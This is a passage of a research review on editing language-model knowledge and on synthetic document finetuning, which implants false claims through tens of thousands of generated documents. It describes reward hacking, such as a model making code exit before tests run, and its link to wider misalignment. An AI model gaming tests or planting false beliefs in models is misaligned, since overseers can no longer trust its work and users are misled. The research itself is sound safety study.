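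When the passage was in the prompt, the model reproduced it less exactly but answered 94.6% of the detailed questions correctly. Deng and colleagues liken prompting to cheating because it doesn't change what the model knows, which is a fair reason to put it in a separate category. But the score also shows that the detailed questions were easy for a model that could use the passage.

UnKE's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Their word overlap with the passage was almost complete on the original question, at 98.7, but fell to 77.7 on a reworded one.

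### Editing several positions

AnyEdit, which *ManiEdit* describes in detail, uses several key-value pairs for a long text. It divides the text into chunks, which are 40 or 50 tokens long in *ManiEdit*'s experiments, and takes the key for each chunk from the last token of the previous chunk. For each chunk, it searches for a value that makes the model write that chunk, while keeping the values for earlier chunks in place. It then writes all the pairs into the weights together. A 370-token document would get about eight pairs.

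Each value now has much less text to produce, but its key appears only right after the model writes the preceding chunk. A question about a fact in the fifth chunk doesn't recreate the end of the fourth, so it probably won't retrieve the right value. AnyEdit is therefore well suited to making a model recite a document from the beginning, but not to answering questions about the middle.

*ManiEdit* (September 2026) keeps this approach but chooses different places to divide the text. If $C$ is the covariance of ordinary keys, it picks the positions with the highest values of

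$$k^\top C^{-1} k,$$

which are those with the most unusual keys. As with ROME, edits at unusual keys disturb other keys less. Compared with chunks of fixed length, the new divisions raised word overlap on reworded questions by an average of 4.6 points.

The main experiments made 500 edits one after another, or 354 on the smallest dataset. On the passages from Deng and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 3 8B's answers to the original questions had these scores:

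| Method | Similarity | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| EvoEdit | 1.7 | 9.8 |
| AnyEdit | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| MOSE | 62.4 | 31.8 |
| ManiEdit | 76.2 | 37.3 |

MOSE multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update. ManiEdit kept Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on three language tasks within about a point of its original level, whereas AnyEdit reduced it almost to zero within 100 edits. But even ManiEdit's model no longer reproduced the passages closely, with an overlap of 37.3.

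The EvoEdit in ManiEdit's comparison is a 2026 method by Lyu and colleagues that restricts each update to directions not used by earlier edits or other protected knowledge. It did better on Qwen2.5, with a similarity of 25.8, and choosing its positions the way ManiEdit does improved its word overlap in all six tests. The comparison didn't include a different method, also called EvoEdit, that Pengfei Cao and colleagues published in 2025 for successive edits in free text. That method combines perturbations of the model's internal representations with parameter merging.

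### Recall that depends on the preceding text

Ordinary next-token training can also use a whole passage as input, without a special question or a list of triples. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (February 2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B this way on the CounterFact paragraphs, using LoRA, a variant of LoRA, or finetuning of selected MLP weights. The researchers then asked the models about each paragraph's facts in order of appearance. Answers were worse for later facts, and word overlap with the correct answer was up to 56% lower for facts after the sixth than for the first.

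To test whether later facts were just vaguer or harder to remember, the researchers put the original preceding text before each question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the right answer rose almost to the level of the early facts. So the model had stored much of the later material but needed the earlier text to retrieve it, which the researchers call context reliance. Some of the recovery could come from clues about the topic in that text, which would help even a model that had never seen the passage.

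They support this with a theorem about a single training step in a very simple transformer. Suppose the new answer really depends on one relevant word, but an unrelated word also appeared earlier in the training text and the model attends to both equally. The relevant word already suggests an old answer. In the theorem's setup, a step of size $\eta$ leads to these scores:

| Words present in the question | New answer | Old answer |
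|---|---|---|
| Both | $\eta$ | 0.5 |
| Relevant word only | $0.71\,\eta$ | 0.71 |

With a step size of $\eta = 0.8$, the new answer wins 0.8 to 0.5 when both words are present, but loses 0.57 to 0.71 when the unrelated word is missing. Training has attached the answer to the combination of words. However, with a step size larger than 1, the new answer would win in both cases. The theorem shows that gradient training can produce context reliance, but doesn't establish the paper's stronger claim that context reliance is inherent to it.

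DocTER seems to show the opposite effect of position. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared the 200 documents in which the new answer appeared earliest with the 200 in which it appeared latest, and both MEMIT and finetuning did better on the late group. They suggest this is because a later answer has more preceding words to connect with. The two results may be compatible, because an answer near the start of a press release may come before its subject, which causes a problem with direction. DocTER tests only one fact per document, and its finetuned models performed close to chance.

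Two remedies didn't work. Splitting each passage into separate sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but made recall of early ones much worse. The researchers think this happened because the separate sentences no longer showed who or what "he" or "it" referred to. Paraphrasing lowered recall at every position, although it helped in experiments on larger synthetic corpora. However, paraphrases usually keep the facts in their original order, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, changing the order mattered more than changing the wording.

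### COIN

The proposed remedy, COIN, trains the model to make the same prediction from a short stretch of text as from the whole passage. For each token, it compares the prediction based on everything so far with one based on only the last $k$ tokens. The complete loss is

$$L_{\text{next token}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1}, \dots, x_t)\big) + \beta\,\|(W - W_0)C\|^2,$$

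with the middle term averaged over the passage. The last term limits how far the edited matrix $W$ moves from the original $W_0$ in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Its $C$ is the same kind of key covariance that ROME uses.

The table gives word-overlap scores for Llama 3 8B on questions about individual facts. The first two columns use the CounterFact paragraphs, with questions phrased as sentences to complete in one column and as ordinary questions in the other. The third uses Deng and colleagues' passages.

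| Method | Sentence completion | Ordinary questions | Deng and colleagues' passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| UnKE | 19.2 | 34.4 | 17.1 |
| AnyEdit | 19.7 | 35.3 | 13.6 |
| AlphaEdit on triples | 34.7 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.0 | 23.7 |
| Finetuning | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

UnKE and AnyEdit were hardly better than no edit, and sometimes worse. A faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers could largely reproduce the methods' original high scores when they tested recitation. The AlphaEdit result helps separate problems with editing from problems with extraction, because the researchers assumed that extraction had correctly produced the triples needed for the test questions. Editing those triples still worked less well than finetuning on the text.

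COIN's reported 25.6% gain in editing success is a relative gain on one component of word overlap, the share of the model's answer that matches the correct one. On Deng and colleagues' passages, that share rose from 31.5% with finetuning to 39.6% with COIN, or about eight percentage points. The relative gains on other measures were smaller. COIN also reduced the decline in recall over the course of a passage from 41.8% to 22.9%.

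The fixed window also creates a risk. Suppose a passage names Marek Edelman once and later says that he moved to London. If the name falls outside the window, COIN trains the model to predict "London" after "he later moved to", whoever "he" is. The researchers acknowledge that different facts need different amounts of context. They checked for damage with a general language benchmark after a batch of 256 edits, but that test probably wouldn't reveal whether the model had started predicting "London" for other people.

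Ordinary finetuning and COIN also did well when the input was a set of separate facts. On *MQUAKE*'s multi-hop questions, the new answer was more probable than the old one 75.9% of the time after COIN, 71.7% after finetuning and 42.0% after ROME. This test is much easier than producing the right answer, but the ranking suggests that training on a complete statement can spread a fact further than rewriting its object.

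### Using edited facts to rewrite a document

*DocMEdit* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses documents as both the input and the expected output. Its dataset contains 37,990 Wikipedia introductions that gained new information between November 2023 and November 2024, with an average of 2.78 new facts each. An edited model receives the old introduction and has to write the updated one, adding the new facts and leaving the rest unchanged.

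Without editing, Llama 2 scored 0.5 for including the entities from the new facts. It scored 7.2 after finetuning and 2.5 after MEMIT, while a system that retrieved facts through a knowledge graph scored 23.9. MEMIT also reduced the score for preserving entities in the unchanged parts, from 55.4 to 34.9. Human judges found both edited models' text less coherent than the unedited model's.

These results partly reflect the age of the models. Even before editing, Llama 2 copied documents inaccurately and lost many entities. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.8 on preservation without editing and 54.5 on the new facts with the same retrieval system. Zeng and colleagues did not edit DeepSeek's weights, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well weight edits would work in a stronger model.

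This task also requires the model to know a fact and decide where it belongs. In a manual review of the errors, 78.4% were unsupported additions, 8.6% were failures to use a new fact and 5.3% were misunderstandings of one. The rest were mostly unnecessary changes of style. All methods did worse as the number of facts per document rose. Retrieval did best with a few facts, but finetuning did better than retrieval with five or more.

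### How much of this is still editing?

An edit, as Meng and colleagues define it, changes one object and leaves everything else as it was. Extracting triples from a document preserves that definition but loses the links between facts, and it gives the editor many requests that interfere with each other because they share a key. AnyEdit and ManiEdit keep the keys, values and algebraic updates of earlier editors, but they train the model to reproduce a sequence of words, so even after a nearly perfect edit the model can be unable to retrieve the facts.

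UnKE and COIN move further from ROME because they train weights by gradient descent. COIN's main loss term is the one used in continued pretraining, but it keeps editing's restriction on which weights may change and its penalty for disturbing ordinary keys. COIN is therefore better described as document learning with a local update, and it taught individual facts better than the methods that stayed closer to ROME.

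Longer texts also make it harder to define which answers an edit should leave unchanged. A triple identifies the one answer that should change, so researchers can test whether related answers stay the same. A report on a new chief executive should change many answers about the company, and nobody has listed which ones should stay the same. Deng and colleagues found that even on single triples, UnKE made more edits successfully than ROME (94.3% against 77.9%) but was less accurate on other facts about the object (68.8% against 76.8%).

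If these methods are a form of document learning, the natural baseline is training on a large amount of synthetic text about the same passage. The comparisons here used the original passage, a list of triples or some paraphrases, so they don't show whether a carefully restricted update can teach a document as well as hundreds of varied retellings.

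## Implanting one claim through many documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting the same false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. They stated the claim in the prompt, edited the weights with the fact editor AlphaEdit, or trained the model on tens of thousands of varied, generated documents that treat the claim as true. The last method is called synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

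One of the claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model could learn to repeat the number without using it for anything else. If it treated the claim as ordinary knowledge, it would also write 450°F into the code for a smart oven, and it might predict that bakeries spend more on maintenance because their ovens run hotter. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how far a model treats an implanted claim as ordinary knowledge. They test whether the model uses the claim in related contexts, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does true statements.

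### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, had already described the basic method. They hoped to use it to replace a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with errors, and to plant beliefs that would lead a misaligned model to give itself away. Slocum and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. It starts from a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and possible consequences. In the cake example, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
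2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and thinks of specific documents of each kind.
3. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, then criticises and rewrites each one.
4. The researchers train the target model with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using next-token prediction.

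SDF's documents for one claim cost about $80 to generate and contain about 20 million tokens, roughly twelve times the 1.7 million or so that EntiGraph produced for each QuALITY article. But models usually began to accept a claim after only 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens.

For plausible claims, several passes through a smaller set of documents worked about as well as one pass through the full set. Implanting implausible claims required a greater variety of documents. For example, belief in the claim that code reviewers routinely skip anything below a certain comment was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same number of training steps on 2,000.

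Stating the claim clearly and consistently across the documents matters most. Citing well-known institutions instead of invented ones made no difference. Wang and colleagues first reported that rewriting the documents greatly increased belief, but they later found that a bug had withheld the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts. After they fixed it, rewriting helped only modestly.

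### The tag and the web pages

Training on 40,000 documents about one subject makes a model bring that subject up too often. One model was trained on the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the disease ALS, did very well in trials and won unanimous support from an advisory committee. When asked for help with a novel about a drug salesperson, the model invented a doctor who reviews Relyvrio's trial results.

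Mixing in ordinary web pages reduces this problem, in the same way that replay limits forgetting. Slocum and colleagues also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and left it out of the loss:

$$-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid \text{tag}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The model learns to write about cakes at 450°F after the tag, but it never learns to produce the tag. Ordinary conversations don't contain the tag, so the model is less likely to mention cakes in them. Together, the tag and the web pages greatly reduced unwanted mentions without much loss of belief in the claim.

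They can also make a model less likely to use the claim where it is wanted. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* that models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but ignored it during tasks. The researchers therefore dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too. Some of their models scored lower on tests of general knowledge and instruction following, and the larger of their two main models ended 2% to 10% of its responses in gibberish.

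### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues grouped their claims by how plausible they expected the model to find them:

| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Bakers bake cakes at 450°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
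| Events after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The last group is the easiest to implant, because the model's training data doesn't contradict the claims. Its results are the hardest to interpret because the researchers picked surprising real events, so the unedited model often favored the false version. At least one claim on their list is true. An attacker did kill one Minnesota lawmaker and wound another on June 14, 2025. The list may give the true version by mistake, since the researchers describe the false versions as ones in which the events didn't happen.

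The researchers implanted each claim separately. For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they broke the universe context into one-sentence facts and edited each fact into the model's weights.

### Using the claim

Three tests measured whether the model used the false claim when it wasn't directly asked about it. In the first, the model did a practical task, such as creating a web page with a baking recipe. In the second, it answered questions about the claim's consequences, such as safety rules for commercial kitchens. In the third, it made rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers discarded unclear responses, so the scores are shares of the clear ones.

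With both prompting and SDF, the model used most of the claims in all three tests, although in the practical tasks it used the egregious claims less than the others. AlphaEdit largely failed. It often implanted one detail or consequence of a claim, but the model didn't connect it with the rest of the claim.

The probability that the base model gave the false answer before training was a good predictor of how well SDF would work, explaining about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

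Larger models weren't harder to convince. Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief stayed level or rose with size.

### Defending the claim

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models. They told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that made the false claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models usually kept it, except for some of the egregious claims.

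Kansas voters in fact rejected the abortion amendment. After the warning about false training, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both gave the correct result. The SDF model answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When asked to find the error in a text containing this false result, the prompted model corrected it and added that 59% of voters had opposed the amendment. The SDF model treated the result as correct and gave a confused objection about when an abortion ban took effect.

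The debates were a weaker challenge than they sound. In the published Kansas debate with the SDF model, the opponent argued that such a narrow vote could hardly have had such quick legal effects, but never mentioned that the amendment had failed.

Evidence was more effective than argument at getting SDF models to abandon the false claim. When a simulated web search returned a description of the real events, they became much less likely to stick to it. But for most kinds of claim, a search result supporting the false claim had a comparable effect on the unedited model. Ordinary knowledge also gives way to an apparently reliable source in the prompt, so this weakness isn't specific to implanted beliefs.

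In tests of six implanted claims with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning didn't consistently reduce belief in the claims. The model changed its position during reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

Egregious claims gave less consistent results. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the inverse cube law in a physics problem but chose the correct law when shown descriptions of both. Belief in such a claim depends on the question, so a single score can hide contradictory answers.

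### Truth probes

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of belief inside the model. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden state $h$ after a statement and estimates the probability that the statement is true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They fitted $w$ and $b$ on 200 statements that put real people, companies and other things into the right or wrong category. They then gave the probe pairs of statements about each implanted claim. A pair counted as belief only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false, which would happen about a quarter of the time if it guessed at random.

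By this measure, both prompting and SDF implanted most claims except the egregious ones. But prompted models abandoned the same claims when challenged, so passing the test is weak evidence of a lasting belief. The probe may detect whatever the model currently treats as true, including claims in its prompt.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single Llama 3.1 8B model and included 20 topics that it hadn't been trained on. They fitted a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

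A probe that detects a false claim may be responding to something other than the model's disbelief. The researchers found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have learned to recognise their style. Training the probe on implanted true claims as well should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

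### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

SDF could use the universe context as it was, while AlphaEdit needed triples. For the cake claim, one edit changed the best baking temperature from 350°F to 450°F, which suits AlphaEdit well. Other sentences were harder to convert, such as a statement about the surprisingly narrow margin of the Kansas vote, which has no short subject and object. Shortening such a sentence removed the context that connected it to the other facts, but keeping the context let unrelated words affect the subject's key. Many of the facts about one claim also share a subject, so their edits can interfere with each other.

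Slocum and colleagues may also have implemented AlphaEdit incorrectly. They describe it as changing the first matrix of the MLP, but the published method changes the second. The mistake could be only in the description, but if their code also changes the first matrix, their results are weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

They tested different ways of phrasing the edits and gave AlphaEdit many rewrites of each fact, but adding more rewrites did not consistently help. AlphaEdit had also generalised poorly from clean single edits in Park and colleagues' tests. Converting the narratives into triples probably lowered its scores here, but is unlikely to be the only reason they were low.

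The larger problem is that the methods differ in several ways. SDF used about 20 million tokens of text and could change weights throughout the model, while AlphaEdit used a list of short facts and changed only selected MLP weights. Training with LoRA on AlphaEdit's list of facts would show how much of the difference in results comes from the text.

### Consequences taught and consequences inferred

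A model may state a claim's consequences correctly because it inferred them or because they appeared in its training documents. The universe context already includes some consequences, and 40,000 documents could include many more.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by changing the number of different prompts used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but much worse on tests of the claim's consequences. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with the rest of its knowledge.

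That may be right, but varied documents probably also state more of the consequences. The model could then produce the same result without inferring anything, because it had read text close to more of the test questions. One could separate the two explanations by removing every document that mentions, say, oven maintenance, and then asking the model about maintenance budgets.

Some of the published answers repeat material the model was taught directly. One of the subtle claims is that traders unconsciously favour prices at certain ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the SDF model recommended it and cited a 2018 study, a brain-scanning experiment, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%. All four come from the universe context. Applying them to a new question may take more than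 memorising the text, but it didn't require the model to work out any new consequence.

Some results suggest that implanted claims spread more widely. The documents were all in English, yet the model expressed the claims just as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. The edits in Qin and colleagues' tests rarely carried over to other languages. The false law of gravity also affected a model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars, though a few of the 40,000 documents used to train it could have mentioned such planets.

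Two later works found less spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. Training on these changed the model's attitude on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed political opinions did affect a later task that measured gender bias. The two works tested different things, since code for an oven needs a temperature, whereas a document about factory farming doesn't imply one correct way to do another task.

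Højmark and Scheurer got models to use implanted facts more often by writing documents closer to the test. In their example, a model has to reorganise a TypeScript program, and documents stating that European regulators prefer cautious programming might not affect its code. Documents about the error handling that the regulators require when reorganising TypeScript services would help more. Putting the test prompts in front of the documents worked best, but it made some models worse at ordinary conversation. The need for such direct teaching suggests that facts spread less on their own than Slocum and colleagues' scores imply. Højmark and Scheurer think the problem may mainly affect smaller models.

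### Belief and pretence

Wang and colleagues loosely define belief as behaving consistently with a fact in a wide range of contexts. A model playing a role can also behave this way. When Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true, it scored well on open questions and on choices between the true and false versions. Neither test can therefore distinguish belief from pretence. The pretending model did badly once it was also told to examine its own reasoning, but the same instruction had little effect on most SDF beliefs.

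In a second test, the researchers wrote situations in which acting on the false claim would cause real harm. A model trained to avoid harm should drop a pretence in these situations. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model kept to the claim much less often than the SDF model did. This is some of the best evidence that SDF does more than teach a role.

An instruction to pretend can also prevent a belief from forming. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by telling it to pretend that some false claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed those claims. Labelling each document as false had a much smaller effect and reduced belief only in egregious claims. The model still learned the plausible ones, even though it could recognise the label when asked.

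*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that SDF doesn't make it easier to find out what a model believes. Researchers have to check an implanted belief with essentially the same methods as any other, and role-play or a change of context can mislead them in both cases.

### Training a model to accept claims in its prompt

SDF requires a new training run for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim before each document, and then tested it on new claims. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

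On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the task easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate also rose with more training but stayed lower.

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger used ordinary SDF to train 25 models on one claim each. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, their single model came close to ordinary SDF for every group except events after the cutoff. In practical tasks, it cited the prompt as its source more often than the ordinary SDF models did, and it gave up claims more easily when a user pushed back. They then used reinforcement learning to discourage the model from citing the prompt. This raised the scores on several tests, but the model may only have learned to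 stop mentioning its source.

The comparison also revealed a side effect of ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger asked each model whether things were real or fictional. The score was the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river, so a perfect score is 1. Models trained by SDF on a single claim lost much of their ability to tell the two apart, while the model trained on many claims kept most of it. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed for either, so those benchmarks would not have detected the damage.

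### Later training as a test of belief

If a model really believes something, the belief should influence what it learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training is scored. For example, a model asked to write a program might make the program exit before any tests run. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes become misaligned in unrelated ways, such as being willing to frame a colleague. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misalignment.

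Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. The model took on this view, judging by tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It described reward hacking more favourably, applied the view in related contexts and kept to it when challenged.

They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems whose tests it could cheat. Models that had read the documents became more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't (higher is worse). Models told in the prompt that hacking was acceptable stayed about as well aligned as models that never learned to hack.

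In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to previously unrelated ethical views. Models that learned to hack then adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association but has difficulty overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad behaviour. Supervised training had similar difficulty replacing old facts in the COUNTER benchmark.

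They also suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment that they were meant to break. Whichever explanation is right, good scores on the belief tests didn't predict how the model would respond to further training. But the acceptability of reward hacking is partly a question of values, so factual claims may behave differently. Someone could test this by implanting the 450°F claim, training the model on a related skill such as designing ovens, and checking whether the claim changes what it learns.
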